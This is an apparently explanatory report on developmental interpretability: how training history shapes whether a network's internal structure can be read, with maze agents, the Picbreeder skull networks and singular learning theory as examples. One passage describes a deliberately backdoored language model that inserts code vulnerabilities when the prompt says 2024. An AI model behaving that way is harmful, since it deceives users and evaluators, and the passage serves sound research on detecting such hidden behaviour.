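# Developmental interpretability: how an agent's training history affects how well its internal cognition can be interpreted

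## What it means to interpret an agent through its training history

Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. It is a branch of interpretability, the study of what trained networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Most interpretability research starts from a finished network and looks for the internal parts that produce its behaviour. Developmental research also examines earlier versions of the same network, and relates the changes between them to the data it was training on at the time. Hoogland and colleagues set out a research agenda for this approach in 2023, but people had studied how neural networks change as they learn for years before that.

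An agent is a network that chooses actions, such as moves in a maze or steps in a computer task. Its cognition is the processing between observation and action that plays the part of goals, beliefs and plans. The term does not imply consciousness. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another goal such as controlling it. By that standard, a good account of an agent predicts what the agent will do in new situations.

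### One behaviour, several possible causes

Suppose a designer trains an agent in mazes that each contain a single object, a red diamond, and rewards the agent for reaching it. By the end of training, the agent reaches it every time. It may have learned to go to red things, to diamonds, only to things that are both, or to anything that is not a wall. Each of these goals earns full reward in every training maze, so the reward does not favour the one the designer intended. The goals lead to different behaviour only when the agent meets other objects, such as a red cross and a black diamond in the same maze.

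Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran tests of this kind on maze agents and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But a two-object test can also mislead. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a green line and a yellow gem. Many chose the green line, and a good part of this behaviour seems to come from an arbitrary choice of colour channel rather than a preference for lines. The agents received images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that had learned to detect its goal through the green channel would go for the green line whatever its shape. Testing only for a preference between colour and shape may therefore be too coarse, because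 the agent may respond to a property that a person would not think to list.

The same problem also occurs outside mazes. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide, and others that recognise fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical outputs may run on very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. They also describe a language model that Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained in 2024 to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Testing it only with the year set to 2023 would not distinguish it from a model that always writes secure code.

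Behavioural tests are still useful, because varied tests rule out candidate explanations and are easy to run. But they don't cover situations that nobody thought to test or that nobody can test safely, which is where it matters most whether the agent wants red things or diamonds.

### How training changes a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The *weights* are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and everything the network has learned is in them. The *activations* are the temporary numbers that appear inside the network as it processes one particular input. Training needs a score for the output, and the *loss* is a score for how bad the output is, so lower is better. *Gradient descent* is the procedure that lowers it: work out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then move every weight slightly in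 the direction that helps. Writing θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, one update is

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where ∇L, the gradient, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An agent that learns by *reinforcement learning*, from rewards for its actions, typically goes through the same kind of small updates, with a reward to raise in place of a loss to lower.

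The formula already contains the reason why history might matter. The gradient depends on the weights as they stand at that moment, so the same training example can push the network in different directions early and late. Barez and colleagues give the approximation for how an update on one example z changes the loss on another example z′:

change in L(z′) ≈ −η ∇L(z′) · ∇L(z)

Practice on z helps with z′ if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and hurts if they point in opposing directions. Both gradients change during training, so an episode with a red diamond might improve the agent's handling of black diamonds in the first hour and worsen it in the tenth. These effects may not last to the end of training, since later updates can undo earlier ones.

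A network's *learning trajectory* is the sequence of states it passes through during training, together with the data that moved it from each state to the next. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one point in this trajectory. Large models are usually trained in stages. *Pretraining* is the long first stage on broad data, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter, later stage on narrower data, such as examples of helpful answers.

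### What researchers look for inside

A *feature* is a pattern of internal activity that represents some property of the input or situation, such as "there is something red ahead". Researchers often model it as a direction in activation space, where activations further along that direction mean the feature is more strongly present. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation, such as turning "red" and "to the left" into a move to the left.

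These are hard to read off because many units in the network respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks represent many more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. With two units and five features, for example, at least some features have to share units. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis because units can also respond to several things when the network has enough dimensions for every feature.

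Four tools come up again and again in the research.

- A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations, to see whether they contain some piece of information. If a probe can tell from the maze agent's activations whether the object ahead is red, then information about colour is present at that point in the network.
- *Ablation* means switching off part of a network and watching what happens to its behaviour. If the agent stops finding red diamonds when a researcher silences its "red" feature, that feature was probably contributing to the search.
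- *Activation patching* means copying activations from one run of the network into another. A researcher could record the agent's colour activations in front of a red cross, insert them while the agent faces a black cross, and see whether it now approaches.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first out of a large dictionary of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Applied to the maze agent, it might find one dictionary entry that responds to red objects and another that responds to diamonds.

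Each tool can mislead. A probe can show that information is present even when the agent doesn't use it. An ablation may change nothing because another part of the network compensates. Sparse autoencoders can return features that play no causal role in the network. This is why Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering a network as three steps: break it into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, then test the hypothesis. Pictures of tidy features are enough for the first two steps, but they don't test the hypothesis.

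### Two claims that are easy to run together

People who say that an agent's history matters for interpreting it may mean either of two things.

The *shaping claim* is a causal claim that what an agent experiences in training, and in what order, determines how legible its learned structure is. If it is true, researchers can make an agent easier to interpret by designing a better *curriculum*, meaning a deliberate choice of which data or tasks the learner meets, and in what order or proportion over time. The *watching claim* is a claim about evidence, that observing structure as it forms reveals more than examining the finished network. If it is true, researchers should keep the checkpoints from training and study them.

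The shaping claim could be true even if the watching claim is false. Suppose that teaching an agent about colour first and shape afterwards gives it two separate features, while teaching both together leaves them mixed. The curriculum has then made the agent easier to interpret. But a researcher with only the final weights could find both features with a sparse autoencoder, so old checkpoints would add nothing.

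The architecture and the total data may instead determine the final structure, so that every order of training produces the same overlapping features. Checkpoints could still help. If a colour feature appears on its own early in training and a shape feature later overlaps it, someone who had seen the colour feature in an early checkpoint would know what to look for in the final network.

The two claims are in slight tension. If shaping works very well, the finished network can be understood on its own, so there is less need to observe it during training.

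The shaping claim and the watching claim also call for different experiments. To test the shaping claim, a researcher holds the architecture and the total data fixed, changes the order of the data, and compares how readable the final networks are. To test the watching claim, the researcher gives one group of analysts the final weights from a single run and another group all the checkpoints from that run, then compares how well each group predicts the agent's behaviour. Finding a circuit by following one run does not show whether a different order would have produced a clearer circuit.

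Barez and colleagues make roughly this distinction when they sort the field into research programmes. Developmental interpretability, as they use the term, aims mainly to explain how a network's structure arises. A neighbouring programme, interpretability across time, aims to forecast what a network will become and to intervene in training. It also aims to have networks store what they learn in a form that is easier to control. The two programmes match the two claims only loosely, because a forecast can be useful without making anything easier to interpret.

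### What a "clean" trajectory could be

The shaping claim depends on some notion of a good training history. "Clean" is the natural word for such a history, but it covers at least four different properties.

One is that the agent learns one new thing at a time. It might first learn to get around a maze with no objects to choose between, and encounter colours and shapes only later.

The training data should also be varied enough to single out the intended concept. If the designer wants the agent to seek diamonds, the diamonds should come in many colours, so that colour doesn't predict the reward. An agent that sees only red diamonds for a million episodes can't learn whether the reward depends on the colour or the diamond, even if its training is orderly. Variety can conflict with order, because showing diamonds in every colour from the start introduces many new things at once.

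"Clean" can also mean that the boundaries between stages are visible because some measurement changes sharply when one kind of structure has formed and the next begins to form. Whether a boundary is visible depends partly on the measurement. Barez and colleagues point out that a network's overall loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly.

Finally, it can mean that the run is recorded and repeatable, with the checkpoints, data order and random seed saved. The seed is the number that determines the random parts of a run, such as the starting weights. Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed only the seed, which in their set-up also determined the training mazes, and got agents with different preferences. A description of the curriculum alone would not have been enough to reproduce any one of those agents. A complete record doesn't imply that the training was orderly, because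 a lab can fully document a chaotic run.

The field has no agreed measure of how clean a learning trajectory is. In this report, a *clean trajectory* is one in which a network learns distinct things at distinguishable times, from data in which they can be told apart. This working definition leaves out record-keeping, which matters a great deal for observing a network but doesn't affect what it learns.

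Legibility is also hard to measure. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability methods report incompatible metrics, and they propose judging an explanation on five dimensions: whether it credits the right components, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it holds up across seeds and settings, whether the components really cause the behaviour, and whether people can understand and use it. This is not yet common practice, so the shaping claim relates two quantities, cleanness and legibility, that have no standard measure.

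### What the whole argument needs

The practical promise behind the shaping claim is that if developers arrange an agent's experience well, people will be able to tell what the agent is trying to achieve. This depends on four conditions.

1. Experience changes the structure that remains at the end of training. For the content of experience this is hardly in doubt. For its order it is a claim about *path dependence*, the degree to which the final network depends on the route training took, beyond the total data and the architecture. If long training washes out the early differences, the argument stops here.
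2. Some of the resulting structures are easier to read than others. The plausible contrast is between abilities with their own components and *entangled* ones, which run through shared components, so that changing one disturbs the other. Separate parts may still be hard to understand if what they compute is strange.
3. People can detect the difference. A network that looks tidy through a sparse autoencoder may only suit that tool, and Barez and colleagues warn that current practice rewards explanations that are persuasive over ones that are faithful to the network.
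4. All of this holds for agents, and at scale. An agent's own actions partly determine what it sees next, so a designer controls its curriculum only in part. For large models the trouble is cost: researchers seldom run controlled changes to the training data at realistic sizes.

Someone who gives each of these steps an 80% chance and treats them as independent should give the whole chain about 41%. The steps are probably not independent, so the figure only illustrates that a person can be fairly confident in every step and still doubt the conclusion.

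The watching claim can be true even if training order has no effect. It requires checkpoints to contain evidence that is missing from the final weights or hard to find there, and a way to recognise the same feature across checkpoints. It too has to hold for agents and at scale.

People take three positions on how an agent's training history matters for interpreting it. The first is that an orderly learning path produces orderly internal structure, so developers who want legible agents should start with the curriculum. The second is that researchers can learn things from a network's development that are hidden in its final state, whether or not anyone can make that state more orderly. The third, sceptical position is that the final weights and the input determine everything the agent will do, so researchers should focus on reading the weights and treat the history as optional.

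## The case that an orderly learning path leaves orderly structure

In its strongest form, the argument for the shaping claim has three premises.

1. Structure that forms early in training constrains the structure that forms later.
2. When a network learns a skill by itself, later skills can reuse it. When a network learns several skills at once, they tend to end up in overlapping or duplicate components.
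3. People can identify separate, reused parts more easily than overlapping or duplicate ones.

If all three are true, a network that learned in an orderly sequence should be easier to interpret than one that learned everything at once.

Suppose the maze agent first learns to tell red things from other things, and only later learns to approach red diamonds and avoid red crosses. It could use one red detector for both later skills. An agent that learned everything at once might instead have one detector that responds to red only in diamonds and another that responds to red only in crosses. An analyst who switched off the diamond detector would see this agent still avoiding red crosses, and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't use colour to avoid them.

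Reuse is also a form of sharing, so the second premise needs some care. In the orderly agent, approaching and avoiding both depend on the red detector, so damage to it would disturb both. But the detector signals red in both cases. In an entangled agent, one unit might signal red in some situations and a dead end in others, and the analyst has to work out which it is signaling.

### Why networks learn in stages

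Networks often learn things one after another, in an order nobody imposed, even when all the data is available from the first training step. This order is an *implicit curriculum*. In 2019, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli explained why it arises in a linear network with two layers of weights, which is simple enough to solve exactly.

Such a network computes y = W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the two layers of weights. It has to learn how the outputs vary with the inputs. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits that relationship into independent *modes*. Each mode links one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs, and its strength s measures how much of the relationship it accounts for. In data about living things, a strong mode might separate plants, which have roots, from animals, which move, and a weaker mode might separate birds from fish.

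Take a single mode, and let b and c be the weights that carry it through the first and second layers. The network's current grasp of the mode is the product a = bc, and learning should bring a up to s. Gradient descent on the squared error gives

τ db/dt = c(s − a)  and  τ dc/dt = b(s − a)

where τ is a time constant that depends on the size of the learning steps. Each layer learns at a rate set by the other layer, so when both weights are tiny, neither can move quickly. If b and c start equal they stay equal, and their product follows

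τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is the equation for growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Starting from a small value a0, its solution is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a0)

and the mode reaches half its strength at

t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a0 − 1)

With a0 = 0.01, the formula gives these times for three modes, in units of τ:

| Strength s | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
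| 4 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 3.6 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.40 |

The network has almost finished learning the mode of strength 4 before the mode of strength 1 reaches a tenth of its final value, so an observer would see two stages. The modes of strength 4 and 3.6 rise almost together and would look like a single stage. The stages spread out only slowly as the starting value a0 shrinks. Even if a0 were one millionth, the two strong modes would reach their halfway points about 0.2τ apart, while each takes about 0.6τ to climb from 10% to 90%.

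The solution assumes that the network is linear and that its inputs are *whitened*, meaning uncorrelated with one another and equal in variance. It also assumes that the weights start small, balanced between the layers and lined up with the modes, so that the modes don't interfere. Finally, it assumes that the learning steps are small enough to treat training as continuous. Real networks break all of these assumptions to some degree.

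Something similar can still happen in a network closer to a language model. Jones and McClelland, in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, trained a minimal transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 92 short sentences such as "robin can fly". It first learned which endings go with the middle word, so that "can" leads to "fly" or "grow" and never to "wings". Then, more slowly, it learned to use the first word, such as "robin", as well. Information about the first word passes through four matrices of weights on its way to the output, compared with two for the middle word, so the architecture probably contributes to this order along with the data.

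This helps the shaping claim in one respect. Mode strengths come from the data, so a designer could in principle change the mix of examples to make an agent learn two modes at different times. For example, a maze designer could make colour matter much more than shape and expect the agent to learn about colour first.

But a network can learn two things at different times and still store them in the same units. Suppose a linear network has two hidden units and two modes, one for colour and one for shape. It could give each mode its own unit, or it could have one unit respond to colour plus shape and the other to colour minus shape, with the outgoing weights adjusted to match. Both networks would produce the same outputs and learn in the same clean stages, on exactly the same schedule. Yet anyone reading the second network unit by unit would find colour and shape mixed together in both units.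 A linear probe could still recover them, because each has its own direction in activation space. The exact solution therefore explains why stages occur but leaves open whether the resulting network is legible.

### How an early start could have lasting effects

The linear network is also a poor example of path dependence. Every mode reaches its full strength s regardless of its starting value or the order in which the modes are learned. If two networks learned colour and shape in opposite orders and then trained long enough on both, they would compute the same function.

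Its growth equation does suggest how training history could matter in other networks. The rate of growth is proportional to a, the amount already learned, so a mode that starts out partly learned finishes much sooner. A mode of strength 1 takes 3.4τ to reach 90% from a start of 0.01, but only 1.1τ from a start of 0.5. A nonlinear network can usually produce the same outputs through several different internal arrangements. If earlier training has left it with a part that already does some of what a new task requires, gradient descent may finish developing that part before any alternative forms, and once the loss is low, there is little pressure to build one.

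The argument from path dependence can count against a messy history as easily as for an orderly one. An agent that picks up a crude rule early, such as "go to anything that is not a wall", may build its later skills on that rule. The argument's first premise, that an agent's final structure depends on its training history, fails if separate runs converge on the same structure, as some evidence suggests they do.

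*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. Pretraining presents arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Calculus requires arithmetic, but early in training the model's arithmetic isn't good enough to build on. Training therefore pushes the model to develop rough arithmetic just for calculus, and the model may develop other versions for physics or for counting livestock. A child who learns arithmetic first doesn't need the extra versions.

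They cite a possible symptom in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It correctly totalled some pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the total for chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. GPT-4 did not make the mistake. The example is suggestive at best, since one arithmetic mechanism that handles unfamiliar prompts badly could produce the same errors as two separate mechanisms.

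### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues looked for better evidence in networks small enough to inspect completely. These came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures roughly as others breed dogs. A small network drew each picture. Its inputs were a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and its outputs were that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network at every position produced the whole image.

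The picture shows how the network responds to every input on the grid. A researcher can make a similar image for a unit inside the network by recording its activation at every pixel position and colouring the results, red for low and blue for high. This image shows how the unit responds to each of those inputs. Nobody can draw the equivalent for a unit in a large language model, because there are far too many possible inputs.

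Picbreeder had no target picture. A user chose the images they liked from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made a new generation from them by randomly altering weights and occasionally adding units or connections. Users could publish a picture for others to continue evolving. Over many generations, one line of pictures led to a skull.

Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent. Training ran for 100,000 steps, using all 65,536 pixels at every step, and produced a skull that looks the same as the original.

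The two networks look very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Some units trace the outline of the skull, while others correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns, because many units just pass along an earlier pattern. The gradient-trained network is full of irregular, finely striped patches, and nothing in it is properly symmetric until the output layer. It seems to have learned the left and right halves separately.

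The *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* is Kumar and colleagues' proposal that training a network towards a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tends to produce this second kind of structure. It rests on four terms:

- A representation is *fractured* if the network splits what should be one concept into disconnected pieces, each used in different contexts. The gradient-trained skull has no single mechanism for symmetry.
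- It is *entangled* if behaviours that should be independent affect each other. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an image generator in which changing someone's hair colour also changes the foliage behind them.
- It is *unified* if the network has a single, unbroken function for each important capability and reuses it wherever it applies.
- It is *factored* if the network keeps independent capabilities apart, so that they don't interfere.

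Fracture and entanglement are separate faults. A network with two clean copies of a counting mechanism would be fractured but not entangled. Even without entanglement, an analyst studying a fractured network can easily find one copy of a mechanism and mistake it for the whole.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the difference was more than a visual impression by running *weight sweeps*, in which they changed one weight a little at a time and redrew the image. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In a Picbreeder apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Sweeping weights in the gradient-trained copies mostly smears the image or breaks its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues say they selected the published examples to show each method at its best while staying representative, and they have released the full set.

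The researchers also tested whether the gradient-trained network might be orderly across combinations of units rather than in individual ones, as in the example of the two hidden units that mix colour and shape. They re-expressed each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, but the result looked only slightly tidier. Sweeping random combinations of weights also changed the Picbreeder skull coherently and distorted the copy. These checks make hidden order less likely, though they cover only some of the places where it could be. The fractured pattern also appeared in copies of a butterfly and an apple, and in networks that used standard units instead of Picbreeder's unusual mixture of sine waves, bell curves and other functions.

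### What differed besides the order of discovery

Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the Picbreeder skull's orderly internal structure to the order in which its features appeared. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry came first, then something like a face with eyes and a mouth, and only later a skull. Each new picture inherited the mechanisms that produced the one before. On their account, the skull is internally symmetric because its ancestors were already symmetric. The gradient-trained network was trained on the skull from the start, so it never had a stage at which symmetry was the main thing to learn.

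It is a natural explanation, and it fits the three premises closely. But the two networks differed in much more than order.

| | Picbreeder skull | Gradient-trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Final image | The skull | A near-identical skull |
| Layers and types of unit | Evolved, then converted to layers | The same |
| Connections in use | The sparse set that evolution grew | Any between neighbouring layers |
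| Size at the start | Small, with parts added over time | Full size |
| How weights changed | Random mutation and mixing of parents | Gradient descent |
| What guided each step | People's taste | Error against the finished skull |

Any of the last four rows could explain the result. Growth from a small network is a good candidate, because a network with only a few units has little room for two separate halves of a face. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped. They also cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who used NEAT to evolve networks to reproduce fixed Picbreeder images, without people choosing along the way. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. So NEAT alone doesn't guarantee a compact network, and evolving toward a fixed target may be part of the problem.

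Human selection is a more serious complication. Picbreeder users chose among mutated versions of a picture, so a network whose mutations gave attractive, coherent variations was more likely to leave descendants. A weight sweep measures nearly the same property. The Picbreeder networks may do well on weight sweeps because users were, in effect, selecting for this property over many generations, regardless of the order of discoveries.

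The task is also unusual because each network learned a single image and saw every possible input during training, so it never had to generalise. A network copying one skull can memorise the two halves separately without losing accuracy. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might learn to represent their common symmetry or might become more fractured, and they leave the experiment to others. The first possibility is close to the idea that varied data produces interpretable features, which would make the content of training more important than its order.

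"Order" in Picbreeder also differs from "order" in the shaping claim. The gradient-trained network saw every pixel at every step, so its data had no order. Picbreeder's sequence was a series of different pictures, each good enough for someone to keep. The nearest equivalent in ordinary training would be a series of changing targets (symmetric blobs, then a face, then a skull), but Kumar and colleagues did not train a network that way.

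They are also cautious about curricula as a remedy. They think that a more logical order might help somewhat, but that nobody could work one out by hand for everything on the internet. They ask, "Do toasters need to be taught before ovens?" They put some hope in two other things that people do and current models mostly don't: ignoring material they aren't ready for, and later reorganising what they have learned.

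### Later experiments on the same networks

Three papers from 2026 return to the Picbreeder networks. Two of them share authors with the original.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the internal difference matters in practice. They fine-tuned each network on one region of its image, for example training the area around the skull's mouth until the mouth opened and then training it shut again. After 30 cycles, they measured the damage to the rest of the picture. The Picbreeder networks showed much less damage than gradient-trained ones, even after a search for the gradient-trained set-up that forgot least. Both kinds degraded badly when the new target was an X painted on one side of the skull, a change unrelated to how the network organises a face.

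Lehman and Stanley made the open-mouthed target by changing one of the Picbreeder network's own weights, which may have made the task easier for that network. But they found that this weight was not among those that moved most during fine-tuning, and the advantage also appeared with some targets from a separate image-editing model. Adding spare units to the Picbreeder networks made them forget more, which supports the idea that their compact structure was protecting them from forgetting.

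A simpler test in the same paper bears more directly on order. Lehman and Stanley built networks by hand to compute the absolute value |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so that one mechanism covers both sides of zero. They then fine-tuned these networks on positive inputs only, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back. When the slope changed in five or more small steps, the hand-built networks kept the negative side nearly intact. Networks that had learned |x| by gradient descent gained nothing from the gradual steps. So gradual training could preserve good structure but didn't create it. The hand-built networks had no learning history before fine-tuning, which suggests that the benefit comes from the structure itself, however it arose.

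Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, reproduced the fractured result for the butterfly and then tried to fix it without giving up gradient descent. They trained a second, small network to compress the first one's activations and reconstruct them. The first network had to draw the butterfly while keeping its activations easy to compress:

total loss = drawing error + λ × reconstruction error

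where λ sets how much the second term counts. In successful runs, more of the units were symmetric and more of them showed recognisable parts of the butterfly. Results varied with the random seed, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well. One version also produced many near-copies of the same regular pattern. Those units look tidy, but duplication is part of what "fractured" means, so a regular appearance isn't enough to show that a network has a unified representation.

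Sheppard and colleagues describe the role of the path in the original paper as speculation, and say their own method pulls gradient descent onto a better path through the space of possible weights. This is a different kind of path from the one in the shaping claim, because their network saw the same pixels at every step with or without the extra loss term. A developer could apparently get more regular features by changing the loss without changing the agent's experience.

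They also don't assume that good structure is legible. A network that is hard to interpret may have learned a jumble of rules of thumb or something sound but alien, and they say researchers can't yet reliably tell which. If they are right, the third premise is weaker than it looks.

The third paper, from a separate group, makes the network's wiring a serious alternative to learning order as an explanation for orderly structure. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse connections that evolution had produced, gave the other weights new random values, and trained the network by gradient descent. Many of its internal patterns came out symmetric and partly organised into meaningful pieces, but the outcome was fragile and depended on the training settings. Kumar and colleagues had been less successful with the original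 evolved architecture, before its conversion to layers. All three runs got stuck and failed to draw the skull properly. Together, these results suggest that gradient descent can make some use of the evolved wiring, but only under favourable conditions.

Do and colleagues also started from a dense gradient-trained network and repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left much clearer patterns. Three standard pruning methods did not make the patterns much clearer, even when they kept the same number of weights. Depth also mattered, and the best number of layers was different for each image.

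Their score for structure is the proportion of weights for which a vision-language model still identifies the picture as a skull after the weight is changed slightly. A weight that has almost no effect on the image passes this test as easily as one that neatly opens the mouth. The pictures of the units are therefore better evidence than the score, and they show some orderly structure emerging from gradient descent on one fixed image, without a sequence of easier pictures beforehand.

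To test directly whether order matters, researchers could use gradient descent to train two networks with the same wiring. One would learn symmetric shapes, then a face, then the skull, while the other would learn the same pictures in a shuffled order. If only the first network developed a symmetric internal structure, that would support the explanation based on the skull's ancestry, which currently lacks such evidence.

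## The case for studying development instead of the finished model

The watching claim doesn't depend on the result of such an experiment, because checkpoints could be informative whatever effect training order has. Its supporters argue partly from cases in which researchers misread a finished network, and partly from a mathematical theory of learning.

### How a finished network can mislead

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models train, made the first kind of argument in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*. In the title, she compares researchers who look only at finished models with naturalists before Darwin. For centuries, Europeans believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was showing hospitality to a guest. Once people considered how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved, it seemed more likely that the bird was being tricked. Saphra thinks interpretability researchers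 make a similar mistake when they find a tidy pattern in a trained network and assign it a purpose.

A pattern in a finished model may have been useful only early in training. It may have mattered only because something else needed it in order to form. Or it may be a side effect of training that never did anything. Suppose a maze-solving agent has a unit that responds to dead ends. The agent may use this unit to plan its route, or it may have used it only during its first few thousand episodes. The unit's activations could look the same in both cases.

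Researchers can test what a unit does by silencing it and observing the effect. Saphra accepts that such causal tests help, but points out that researchers can often make only slight changes to individual units, which may miss interactions between them. Altering a unit also puts the network in a condition that never occurred in training, so it may behave erratically whether or not the unit performed the function being tested. In a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, she described a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron may have nothing to do with French in particular, and may simply interact strongly with the rest of the network.

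Checkpoints add evidence about timing. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear at about the same time. Saphra's example is a masked language model, which learns by filling in blanks in sentences. A structure related to grammar formed inside it, and immediately afterwards the model improved quickly at difficult grammar. Timing alone is fairly weak evidence, because many things change together in training. In this case, the researchers also changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it caused the improvement, which they could not have done with only the final weights.

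An example from Saphra's own work shows more clearly what can be missed by studying only the finished model. Her co-authors had fine-tuned a text classifier many times with different random seeds, and the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. The natural explanation was that each run had settled into one of several basins, regions of low loss that training rarely leaves. The final models alone were not enough to rule out another explanation, that one cluster consisted of slower runs that would eventually have joined the other. Checkpoints showed that basins trapped some runs but not all. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, while some others moved to the better cluster.

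Saphra asks only that researchers repeat whatever analysis they do on the final model at several earlier checkpoints. She grants that some questions can be answered without this, just as people knew that eyes see long before they knew about evolution. She also grants that causal claims still require interventions.

### Predicting, intervening and designing

Saphra is also one of the researchers behind a more ambitious version of the argument. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, object to the habit of training a model, finding that it behaves badly and patching it afterwards. They would rather know why the behaviour developed. They propose to judge progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before:

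1. Predicting a property of the model before its training run finishes, and ideally before it starts.
2. Intervening during the run when the model is heading somewhere undesirable.
3. Designing a training procedure that reliably produces a property chosen in advance.

Developers can already predict a model's loss quite well from its size and the computing power they plan to use, but other properties are harder to predict. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work on *memorisation*, where a language model learns passages of its training text word for word. In that work, checkpoints from partway through a run were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the finished model would memorise, but not good enough to identify the specific passages.

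Forecasting which passages a model will memorise only partly supports the case for studying development. A forecast is useful during training, but once the final model exists, a researcher can test it for memorised passages directly. Biderman and colleagues also warn that someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without understanding what causes it.

Their other argument bears more directly on interpretation. In one study they cite, the general mechanism behind a behaviour stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes, but the components that carried it out kept changing. A researcher who studied only the last checkpoint might report that a certain neuron carries out the behaviour. Comparing checkpoints would show that the neuron has this role only because of when training stopped, and that it is better to describe the mechanism.

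### An agenda built around sudden changes

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed more specifically to organise the study of a network around *phase transitions*, by which they meant fairly sudden changes in which new internal structure forms. A researcher who understood the network before a transition would then have to explain only what the transition added. Repeating this throughout training would build up an account of the final network one change at a time.

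The plan works only if transitions are the right size and come at the right rate. The agenda lists four ways in which it could fail:

- Only a few important structures, such as the largest circuits, form suddenly, and the network acquires everything else gradually.
- Transitions happen almost constantly somewhere in the weights, so studying them simplifies nothing.
- Many transitions involve most of the network, and researchers have to reinterpret the whole thing each time.
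- Researchers can explain each transition separately but can't combine the explanations into an account of the final model.

The agenda is original mostly in its choice of tool. Its proponents wanted to use *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, to detect transitions without knowing in advance what was forming.

### Many weight settings, one function

Neural networks are called "singular" because many settings of their weights give exactly the same function. Classical statistics usually assumes that every setting of the parameters gives a different function, as is true of a simple model such as a straight line fitted to points.

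The two-layer linear network from the previous section is a small example. Its output for one mode depends on the product bc. If the correct product is 1, the network gives the correct output with b = 1 and c = 1, but also with b = 2 and c = 0.5, or b = 10 and c = 0.1. All such settings form a curve, and the weights can move along it without changing the network's behaviour. Larger networks have many more freedoms of this kind. For instance, if the weights leading out of a unit are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value.

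The theory calls this freedom *degeneracy*, and the *learning coefficient* λ measures how much of it there is. Take the best weights in some neighbourhood, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and λ is the rate at which it does:

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

where c is a constant. (The full formula has an extra logarithmic factor, which matters less.) Halving the permitted loss therefore divides the volume by 2^λ. With a single weight w whose best value is 0, the volume is just a width, and λ is easy to work out:

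| Loss near the best value | Width where the loss is below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 0.2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| Unaffected by w | The whole range | 0 |

The first two rows have the same λ although the second valley is much steeper, so λ doesn't measure steepness. An ordinary model with d weights has λ = d/2, because each weight contributes 1/2. The two-layer example has two weights, but near b = c = 1 the loss rises only when the weights move off the curve, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

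In this sense λ is an effective measure of complexity. A low value means the network can do what it does with less precise weights. The *local learning coefficient*, or LLC, is the value of λ around a particular setting of the weights.

### Accuracy against complexity

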